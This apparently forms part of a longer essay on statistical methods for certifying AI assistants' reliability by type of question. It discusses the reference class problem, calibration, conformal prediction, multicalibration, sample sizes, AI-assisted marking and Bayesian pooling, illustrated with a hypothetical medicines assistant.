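Results by question type are only as useful as the list of types. Suppose a parent in Finland asks an assistant, in Finnish, how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 16 kilograms. This is a medical question, a question about a child's dose and a question in Finnish, and the assistant may have a different success rate on each kind. Here are some invented test results:

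| Type of question | Questions in the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,000 | 94% |
| Medicine, asked in Finnish | 100 | 91% |
| Paediatric dosing | 200 | 86% |
| Paediatric dosing, asked in Finnish | 8 | 75% |

If the standard is 90%, the parent's question belongs to two types that pass and two that fail. The last row describes the question best, but its rate is based on only eight questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 93%. An even narrower type, such as paracetamol for a child of exactly this weight, might contain only the parent's question. The success rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and nobody could tell which without already knowing the correct dose.

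### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes, its frequency differs from class to class, and nothing about the event determines which class is the right one to use. The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the table, that advice rules out the last row but leaves two candidates, paediatric dosing at 86% and Finnish medical questions at 91%. Neither class contains the other, and only one meets the standard.

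In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty affects versions of all the leading accounts of probability, including some that treat it as a degree of belief, although many people think it affects only those who define probability as frequency. His solution was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the assistant's answer has one probability of being right given that the question is about a child's dose and another given that the question is in Finnish, but no single probability apart from such conditions. Hájek accepted that people still have to work out which of these probabilities to act on. But his view suggests a good rule for assessors, which is to state the class of questions behind every success rate they publish.

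There is a similar dispute about the odds that doctors give individual patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting these odds as degrees of belief about the patient, which would avoid some of the problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should count, and that Fuller's proposal does not address it. An AI system's stated confidence in an answer raises the same difficulty, because the number has to be based on a record on some class of questions.

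Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have a closely related puzzle called the *generality problem*. According to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) ask which process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. A repeatable type of process does have one, but the process that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types at once. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising maples by their leaves is much more so. Because the window is solid, though transparent, Smith also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally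 a very unreliable process.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. The choice of type must follow a general rule, it must give plausible verdicts, and it must not presuppose the judgment it is supposed to support. A theory with only two types, beliefs based on adequate evidence and beliefs based on inadequate evidence, would break the last condition. Certificates can break these conditions too. A developer who chooses the question types after seeing the results is not following a general rule, and a certificate for "questions within the assistant's competence" would be true of any assistant.

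They consider the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They reject a proposal to group beliefs that are equally general, such as all identifications of an animal's species, because accuracy varies within such a group. Most people recognise a nearby giraffe but easily mistake crocodiles for alligators. A list of equally broad medical topics could fail for the same reason.

Michael Bishop thinks that rival accounts of justified belief all face the generality problem too. If so, it is no special objection to reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of the dispute as empirical, because it depends on how often people agree when they judge reliability. Olsson is fairly optimistic that they do agree, but thinks settling the matter will take more experiments.

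An assessor only needs a way of dividing questions, fixed before the test, that predicts success on new questions better than the alternatives do. This is easier than the reliabilist's task of finding the one true type for each question.

### Subject, demands, language and harm

Dividing questions by subject is obvious and easy to understand, but each subject contains both easy and hard questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one.

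ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) divides questions by the abilities they demand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each level has a description and three examples. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

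Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate at each level, using only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and define the ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This addresses the complaint that an average depends on the mix of questions in the test. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the questions selected for the natural-science scale right, and its ability was 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

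But a 50% chance of success is no use to a parent. A certificate would need to give the difficulty level at which the assistant is right, say, 99% of the time. That level is harder to estimate because it depends on rare failures on easier questions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict from the 19 numbers whether a model would answer a question correctly. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score 0.5. Across 15 models, the weighted average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks excluded from training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were excluded. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly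 worse on excluded tasks, at 0.79. A general rating would score 0.5 because it makes the same prediction for every question.

Microsoft describes these predictions as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this appears to be a mistake. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. The ADeLe Team, writing after the method appeared in *Nature*, gives 0.85 for GPT-4o on unseen tasks.

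The 15 models are also old. The drop on unseen benchmarks was largest for those that reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do. Zhou and colleagues think one cause was that too few questions were hard enough for the stronger models to get wrong.

The exact choice of scales may not matter much. Six of the 19 numbers predicted success about as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team considers the initial list less important than testing it against models' real results. Such testing gives an assessor the kind of general rule Conee and Feldman demand, which is to keep the division that predicts best. The team also warns against deriving the list from a factor analysis of many models. If every current model were equally bad at paediatric dosing, they would not differ on it, so no factor for it would appear.

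ADeLe also gives some reason to distrust the labels on existing tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the scales detected. For nine of them, the two lists had nothing in common. The criterion is strict, because a test can fail it by covering too narrow a range of difficulty. Still, an assessor should check what the questions in a "reasoning" test require before basing a reasoning certificate on it.

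None of the 18 scales covers a question's language. The parent's question would get much the same ratings in Finnish as in English, though perhaps a higher one for unusualness, so ADeLe could miss a large gap in how well a system answers in the two languages. Software can detect a language easily, and an assessor can translate one set of questions into several languages to keep the difficulty roughly constant. But dividing by language as well multiplies the number of types, so that twenty subjects in the European Union's 24 official languages would make 480.

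Questions can also be divided by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Harm should determine the standard a system must meet, while subject, demands and language should determine what to measure, because the danger of a mistake doesn't indicate how often mistakes happen. Researchers who study confidence often leave harm out. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) treat all errors in medical answers as equally important in their main experiments and suggest weighting them by clinical significance in future work.

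For the Finnish parent, "paediatric dosing" is a better type than "medicine" because the assistant's success rate is clearly lower on dosing questions and a wrong answer can do more harm than most.

### Who assigns the question

During a test, the assessor knows the type of every question, but in ordinary use somebody has to work it out. Users could choose a label, but a parent with a feverish toddler may not think to choose "paediatric dosing". The developer could use software to classify each question, but developers have an interest in assigning doubtful questions to types where their systems passed.

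An assessor can guard against this by testing the sorting software together with the assistant. The certificate would then give the assistant's success rate on the questions the software puts in each type, including those it puts there by mistake. The tests of ADeLe already work this way, because errors in GPT-4o's ratings make the predictions worse.

Even so, an average can hide the harm from mislabelled questions. Imagine an assistant that receives 900 questions about adult doses and 100 about children's doses. It answers 98% of the adult questions correctly. The software wrongly labels ten of the children's questions as adult ones, probably because they don't mention a child, as in "How much paracetamol can I give her?" The assistant is likely to make the same mistake and give an adult dose. If it gets only two of the ten right, accuracy on everything labelled "adult dosing" falls from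 98% to 97.1%. The certificate still looks sound, although eight parents have received a wrong dose.

The opposite mistake, labelling a question about an adult as one about a child, mostly causes unnecessary caution. When the type is unclear, the software could therefore show the lowest success rate among the possible types. Better still, the assistant could ask who the medicine is for, which would improve both the answer and the label.

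### A confidence for every answer

One response to these difficulties is to certify no types at all and have the assistant attach a confidence to each answer. The parent would see "93%" beside the dose and wouldn't need to know which class the question belonged to. That number could reflect the drug, the child's weight, the language and the wording. It could also be lower for a hard question about a rare epilepsy drug than for an easy one about paracetamol, whereas a certificate for paediatric dosing gives both the same 86%. And it would be available for questions that combine medicine and law, or that no assessor had thought of.

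ADeLe's results give some grounds for optimism. Its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by only about two percentage points on average for tasks left out of training, and by about four for unseen benchmarks.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it marks "90%" are correct. But an assistant that is right 90% of the time could mark every answer "90%" and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones. To be useful, the numbers also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often they are.

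An assistant with good confidence scores can abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it has 98% confidence in its answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and 75% in its answers to the other 400, and both figures are accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 112 wrong. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it gets only 12 wrong but also withholds 300 correct answers. This loss may fall mainly on one group. If most of the low-confidence questions are in Finnish, the assistant will give Finnish speakers few wrong answers, but it will hardly ever answer their questions.

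Calibration, like a general rating, is an average. Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers "90%", half of them about law and half about medicine. If 49 of the legal answers and 41 of the medical ones are right, then 90 of the 100 are right and the calibration is perfect. Yet the answers marked "90%" are right 98% of the time in law and 82% of the time in medicine. The answers this assistant marks "90%" are one more reference class, and the parent's question belongs to it as well as to all the others.

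### A guarantee on average

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can turn even poor confidence scores into a guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect 999 questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions that users will ask.
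2. For each one, record a score for how implausible the system finds the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, give every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The new question comes from the same source as the other 999, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the right answer. In general, for any chosen error rate *α*:

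P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

This guarantee holds however bad the system is, but a bad system has to give larger sets, and a parent who receives four possible doses still has no usable answer. The guarantee can fail if users' questions come from a different source from the calibration questions, for example if Finnish parents start using an assistant that the assessor calibrated on questions in English. For longer texts, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted the method to remove uncertain claims until all the remaining ones are correct with the chosen probability.

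A 90% guarantee applies to questions on average. If half the questions are about adults and half about children, a system could include the right answer 95% of the time for adults and 85% for children and still meet the guarantee, even though its error rate would be three times as high for children.

The parent wants a 90% guarantee for this particular question. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues explain why that is impossible without further assumptions. The basic theorem, from earlier work by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, applies to predicting a number, such as a dose, when cases vary so much that no exact case has any real chance of recurring. If a method learns from a finite sample and guarantees a success rate of 1 − *α* for essentially every individual case, whatever the true pattern in the data,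 the ranges it gives must be infinitely long on average. Data from other cases can never rule out that this one is an exception, so the method can meet the guarantee only by allowing for almost any dose.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, 90% success for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all questions. A crude way to achieve it is to aim for 99% success overall. At most 1% of the answers are then wrong, so even if all the errors fell on a group with a tenth of the questions, that group's error rate would be 10%. The researchers proved that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size or larger.

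### Guarantees for named groups

Much better guarantees are possible if the assessor lists the groups in advance. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence scores to be calibrated within every group on the list, up to a small error *ε*. The groups can overlap, so the parent's question can count as medical, paediatric and Finnish at once.

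A computer compares the average confidence in each group with the actual accuracy. If they differ by more than *ε*, it shifts the confidence scores in that group to close the gap. It then checks every group again, because the shift may have created a gap in an overlapping group. The full method also makes these comparisons separately at each level of confidence. In the invented test results, an assistant that marked every medical answer "94%" would be eight points too confident about paediatric dosing and three points too confident about Finnish questions. With *ε* set at five points, only the paediatric scores would need correcting.

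The process must end because each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores by at least *ε*² times the group's share of the questions, and the squared error can't fall below zero. If *ε* is five points and every group makes up at least 5% of the questions, the process makes at most 8,000 corrections, which is little work for a computer.

The number of test questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so using hundreds of groups is feasible. But the number also grows as the smallest group gets rarer. Paediatric dosing in Finnish, with only eight questions, would need more testing before anyone could calibrate a system on it.

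Even with multicalibration, the parent may be left with two confidence scores for the same question, because two sets of scores could be calibrated on every listed group and yet give it 90% and 70%. If they disagreed like this on a thousand questions, the assessor could check the answers. Their accuracy can't be close to both 90% and 70%, so at least one set of scores must be wrong there, and the assessor could correct it. A single question has no success rate to compare the scores with.

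The list of groups is itself a list of question types. Confidence scores can replace types only if they remain trustworthy when the subject changes, without anyone having to check each subject.

### When the subject changes

A method that works on one type of question may fail on another. In *Trust in One Round*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of telling GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones. One used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one, was 0.68 on both FEVER, a set of factual claims, and WikiBio, a set of biographies. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its AUROC was 0.26, so it scored the wrong answer higher about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing.

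Yang and colleagues combine the embedding with measures of how smoothly a second model's internal representation changes from word to word. They say the combination is robust when the subject changes and avoids the collapse on SciFact, but it scored only 0.34 there, while the best of the ten methods scored 0.54.

The SciFact figure is odd and needs some caution. The researchers seem to have trained the method separately for each subject, so it should have learned which way the signal pointed. Yet reversing its scores would have produced an AUROC of about 0.74, which hints at some mismatch between the training and test questions. Another table in the paper gives 0.35 for what appears to be the same method on the same data. The researchers also tested a change of subject more directly by training one version on a mixture of all three sets. The embedding method again did much worse on SciFact,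 and also on TruthfulQA, which was left out of the training.

Ermilova and colleagues tested small models on medicine, maths and programs in a toy language with eight commands. They trained detectors to spot wrong answers from up to 15 signals, such as the probability the model assigned to the words it chose. In the abstract they call the detectors transferable across subjects, but later they describe the transfer as "heterogeneous rather than universal". Each new subject or model also needs its own calibration data. In medicine, the models' assessments of their own answers did not correlate with whether those answers were right, although earlier studies had found a correlation.

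A signal can also fail when the subject stays the same. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, a detector using all 15 signals scored 57% on one batch of maths problems but 50% on the next. The share of correct solutions had risen from 29% to 72% between the batches, so the detector had learned from a very different mix of correct and incorrect solutions. In medicine, average uncertainty about the next word was a good signal for one small model (81%) but useless for another (50%).

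Calibrating confidence also requires deciding which answers are correct. Ermilova and colleagues had two AI graders mark the same 6,845 maths solutions. One accepted 94% and the other 50%. A confidence of 90% could look too low under the first set of marks and far too high under the second.

These models were small or old, and leading models may have better signals. A clinic would still need evidence that those signals work on medical questions, which would require testing medical questions as a group.

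Still, a much shorter list of types can be enough if the assistant gives a confidence score with each answer. If its scores are lower on the hard questions within paediatric dosing, an assessor has less reason to certify every drug separately. The assessor could start with broad subjects and languages, and split one when fresh questions showed that accuracy or calibration varied enough within it to fall below the standard for some users. The Finnish parent would see a confidence score for the dose and a note on whether anyone had checked such scores on children's doses and on questions in Finnish.

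## Designing an audit that reports by type of question

The maker of Heron, a hypothetical assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines, wants it certified for four types of question: adult doses, children's doses, interactions between medicines, and side effects. The assessor has to state the claim the certificate will make, define the types, collect questions, decide what counts as an error, mark the answers, work out what the marks support, and set an expiry date. The order matters because an assessor who has already seen the marks can choose a claim to fit them.

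### Writing down the claim

The claim that Heron is "reliable on adult doses" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that when members of the public ask Heron 2.3 about adult doses, at most 1% of its answers contain a serious error, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if Heron's true error rate were above 1%, the test would pass it at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

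The claim is about questions people will ask in future. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on such questions *generalized accuracy*, as distinct from *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in a test. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) explains that generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because a different set of questions could have given a different score.

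Zhu's study of benchmark scores is a good example of fixing a threshold in advance. Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share of the variation by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. Such discipline seems unusual. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

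Each type also needs a written definition before the test, because any question belongs to many classes at once. The assessor has to decide, for example, whether paracetamol for a 17-year-old counts as an adult dose. Two people can then sort a trial batch separately to see whether they agree. Labelling questions as easy or hard by judgement alone is risky. When NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on a science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

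### Looking for errors and counting them

Zhao distinguishes fault-finding tests from acceptance tests, which estimate how often a system will fail in use. Zhao compares the first to a driving instructor, who makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and the second to an examiner, who follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. Developers need to find faults to fix them, but the number they find doesn't show how often users will run into them.

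Suppose a pharmacist writes the 200 trickiest dosing questions she can think of, and Heron gets 40 wrong. Its error rate on her test is 20%. If such questions make up 1% of what people ask, and Heron gets 0.2% of the others wrong, its error rate in use is only about 0.4%:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.4%

Her test can also miss important faults. If she doesn't think to include the misspelt drug names that real patients type, she may find nothing wrong with an assistant that fails on them every day.

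Tricky questions can contribute to an estimate if the assessor knows how common they are in actual use and weights them accordingly, as in the sum above. But as Zhao points out, weighting cannot make up for kinds of question the test left out.

### How many questions

If Heron's true error rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance that it answers *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate above *p* with 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough questions to make that chance 5% or less:

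(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Highest error rate allowed | Questions needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free answers gives nearly the same limit, which is handy for checking a developer's claims.

These numbers are for a single type of question. AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, has 42 topics, so certifying an error rate below 1% on each would take 42 × 299 = 12,558 questions, all answered without an error. Even then, the confidence level would apply to each topic separately, not to all 42 together. If an assistant's error rate were just above 1% on every topic, about two of the 42 would pass by luck.

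To be 95% confident that all 42 claims are true together, the assessor can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of a mistake by the number of claims. Each topic then has a risk of about 0.12% and needs 670 questions, for a total of 28,140. Someone who asks only about tax might be content with the separate claim for tax, but an assessor who publishes all 42 results should use the correction, because readers will pick out the topics that passed.

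The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, an average of 143 per topic. If a model made no errors on a topic of that size, the result would rule out only error rates above about 2.1%. If it made seven errors, or 5%, the result would rule out only rates above about 9%. A test can therefore be large enough to rank models overall but much too small to certify them by topic.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. If Heron's true error rate were 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. The assessor can allow some errors by asking more questions:

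| Errors allowed | Questions per type for a 1% limit | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 12 | about 1,950 | about 81% |

An audit would therefore need about 82,000 questions to give good systems a fair chance of passing on all 42 topics. The assessor must choose a row before the test, because an assessor who starts with 299 questions, finds an error and then keeps adding questions until the system passes has more than a 5% risk of certifying a bad system.

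### Collecting the questions

An acceptance test needs a random sample of the questions people actually ask. Heron's own records are the obvious source, provided users consent and the company removes personal details. The assessor should draw the sample, since the developer has an interest in the result. The assessor should also keep the original wording, because correcting the spelling or adding the patient's age would make the questions easier. If a question makes sense only after earlier messages, the test should include those messages too.

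Existing benchmarks are often a poor substitute for a dedicated audit. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) prints a sample question from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, which asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The question is a reasonable test of a model's memory, but few people will ever ask it. The benchmark also rules out search tools, so its results may not apply to an assistant that looks things up.

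Records also have gaps. People may have stopped asking about subjects that Heron refuses to discuss, and a new product has no records. Rare types of question are hard to find. If one question in 10,000 is about children's epilepsy drugs, the assessor would need to search about three million records to find 299 such questions.

The questions must also be new to the assistant. Suppose Heron's true error rate is 5%. Its chance of answering 299 new questions without an error is less than one in four million. But if it has memorised the answers to 270 of them from its training data, only the other 29 test it, and its chance rises to 23%.

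NIST has started a programme that guards against such leaks by testing volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed-off environment (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme can't yet test Heron's answers about doses. An assessor who tests an assistant over the internet has to send the questions to the company's servers, so it is safest to use each question once and publish it afterwards, which also lets outsiders check the marking.

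### What counts as an error

Heron might give the right dose but leave out a warning about alcohol. Before marking starts, the assessor has to decide whether that is an error and how serious it is. The assessor could classify an error as serious if following the answer could put someone in hospital or cause lasting harm, and as minor otherwise. Without this distinction, an overdose would count the same as a misspelt brand name. Declining to answer isn't an error under this rule, but the audit needs to limit how often an assistant can decline, because one that declined every question would never make a mistake.

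The assessor must also decide how many attempts to allow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. Allowing three attempts may suit a programmer who can run all three programs and keep the one that works. But a patient who gets three different doses can't tell which is right, so only Heron's first answer should count on dosing questions.

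Repeating a question can show whether errors are consistent. NIST compared two tests on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models' answers to the same question varied more from one attempt to the next on the logic test. Asking twice would therefore be more likely to reveal a mistake about logic than one about a table, even though the average scores were about the same.

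### Marking the answers

Human markers miss some errors. If Heron's markers notice only four in five serious errors, a true error rate of 1% will look like 0.8%. The assessor would then need 373 answers with no serious errors found, instead of 299, to support the same claim.

Using another AI model to mark the answers is cheaper, but its mistakes can outnumber the real errors it finds. Suppose Heron makes serious errors in ten of 2,000 answers, or 0.5%. The marking model catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the good answers, or about 40. The measured error rate is therefore about 2.4%, nearly five times the true one.

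If *c* is the share of real errors that the model catches and *f* is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the assessor can correct for this:

true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives 0.5%, as it should. But the assessor has to estimate *f* from answers that people have also marked. If the model wrongly flagged 4 of 200 good answers, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%, and the corrected error rate anywhere from zero to about 2%.

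*Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in its pass mark. The method combines a large set of answers marked by a model with a small set marked by people, and the pass mark depends partly on how precisely the small set measures the model's marking mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that evaluators now commonly calculate statistics from a model's uncorrected marks.

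Another option is to let the model pass difficult cases to people. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it sends the answer to a human reviewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses human-marked examples to set the cut-off so that errors among the model's verdicts stay below a chosen rate. For Heron, that rate would have to be well below 1%, and a cut-off set on questions about adult doses might not work for questions about children's doses.

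When errors are this rare, people might as well mark every answer. At five minutes each, the 299 answers for one topic take about 25 hours. Marking all 12,558 answers for 42 topics would take about 1,050 hours, or twice that if two people mark each answer. The cost is substantial, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

### Questions that come in groups

The sample sizes above assume that the questions are independent. Suppose Heron's 299 questions about interactions cover only 30 pairs of medicines, with about ten wordings of each. If Heron gets one wording right, it will probably get the other nine right too, so the assessor learns little more from 299 questions than from 30. Thirty error-free results rule out only error rates above 9.5%.

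Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of an average score when questions come in groups. (An average plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval.)

SE_grouped = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

SE is the usual standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

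Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. The MGSM test has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. Grouping DROP's 9,622 questions by the 588 passages they were about made the standard error 3.05 times as large, equivalent to having about 1,000 independent questions.

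The formula fails when an assistant does extremely well. If Heron makes no errors, every score equals the average and the standard error is zero, as if the test had proved that Heron was perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn more generally against using error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The calculation for error-free answers avoids this problem, but the assessor should count groups instead of questions. The simplest way to do this is to use one question from each group.

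Adding new questions reduces uncertainty more than repeating the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs can also disagree more than simple sampling theory predicts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports signs of this on a maths competition and on a test of using software tools, so confidence limits based on that theory may be too narrow.

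### Borrowing evidence from similar types

For rare types, the assessor may have only twenty questions and no prospect of getting 299. The assessor can then use *partial pooling*, which estimates one type's reliability partly from results on similar types. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tests with fewer than 20 results each, partly because running a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

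HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, treats each type's success rate, *p*, as a draw from a shared bell curve. The curve is in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps every rate between 0 and 1. The results from all the types determine the curve's centre and width. The fewer questions a type has, the more its estimate moves from its own data towards the centre.

In the researchers' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw scores, because with so many questions the estimate for each type depended little on the other. HiBayES estimated overall performance at about 65%, halfway between the two, whereas the plain average over all questions was about 78%. The midpoint, which Luettgau and colleagues consider more intuitive, is the right figure for someone who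 asks equal numbers of each type.

The starting assumptions matter much more in a small test. In this example, the researchers assumed the bell curve was probably narrow, with less than a 5% chance that its standard deviation exceeded 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points for scores near 50%. The real gap between coding and reasoning was about 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of questions provided enough data to easily outweigh that assumption, but twenty per type might not have.

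HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed, pools types within a domain, such as Python and C++ within coding, but treats the domains themselves as independent. Each type starts with an expected success rate *μ* and a strength *ν*, which works like a number of imaginary questions already answered. If *μ* and *ν* are fixed, the estimate after *k* correct answers to *n* real questions is:

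(*k* + *μν*) / (*n* + *ν*)

Suppose Heron gets 12 out of 20 questions about children's epilepsy drugs right, or 60%. It gets about 80% on similar types of question, so the assessor sets *μ* at 80% and *ν* at 50. This is a Beta(40, 10) prior, which works as if Heron had already got 40 questions right and 10 wrong. The estimate becomes (12 + 40) / (20 + 50), or 74%. If the standard were 70%, Heron would pass despite getting only 60% of the epilepsy questions right. The 95% interval would run from about 63% to 84%, which excludes that 60% score.

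The low score could be bad luck. If Heron's true success rate were 80%, it would get 12 or fewer right about 3% of the time, so among 42 types an assessor should expect one or two scores this low by chance. Pooling is a sensible way to avoid overreacting to such scores, but it also hides any type that really is weak. Asking more questions would show whether Heron is weak on this type. If it got 120 out of 200 right, the same prior would raise the estimate only from 60% to 64%.

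HIP-LLM uses a range of assumptions to avoid relying on a single one. In one illustration, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 questions. Under the simple formula, those assumptions would put Heron's epilepsy score between 72% and 85%. A wide range doesn't help if all the assumptions in it are optimistic. In HIP-LLM itself, the results also adjust *μ* and *ν*, but only slightly when there are few questions.

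Deciding which types count as similar is just as important. HIP-LLM's experiments pooled BoolQ and RACE-H, the two reading tests on which GPT-4o's reported scores differed by 36 points. With only a few RACE-H questions, pooling would have raised the RACE-H score towards the higher BoolQ score. Keeping law separate from coding avoids that mistake between domains, but it ignores the evidence that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others.

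The experiments don't show much benefit from pooling. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the true overall reliability was 58.60%. With 100 to 1,000 questions per type, HiBayES estimated 57.50%, and a method that treated every type separately came slightly closer, at 57.82%. Both used the correct mix of questions. HIP-LLM's estimates ranged from 57.38% to 58.16%. With ten times as many questions, its reported medians were about 58%, but its 90% interval started at 58.32%. A median can't fall outside a 90% interval, so at least one of those figures is wrong. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* is more favourable to pooling. On a test of AI agents, models like those in HiBayES estimated the effect of extra reasoning, and their estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a rival method's.

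HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, so the researchers started a new session for every question. They then asked about 300 BoolQ questions in one long session to see how much conversation built up. To model this memory's effect, they raised the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%, and the overall estimates rose smoothly. But this adjustment leaves out the main danger: linked answers contain less information than independent ones, which should widen the intervals.

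An assessor should therefore certify a system for a type of question only on its results for that type. Pooled estimates are still useful for deciding where to test next and for giving users a rough figure for a rare type, clearly marked as an estimate.

### When the certificate should expire

A certificate describes the configuration the assessor tested. In Zhao's account, an assistant's configuration includes the model, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the software that routes questions between models. A change to any of these can alter the answers. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The right answers can also change, for example when a regulator lowers a maximum dose.

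Repeating the full test after every small change would be very expensive. One solution is to list in advance which changes need a full test and which need only a quick check, much as the FDA did for UpDoc. If Heron's error rate had risen to 3%, a check with 59 new questions would have an 83% chance of catching at least one error. But 59 error-free answers can only support an upper limit of 5% on the error rate, so a quick check can't justify a 1% certificate for a new model.

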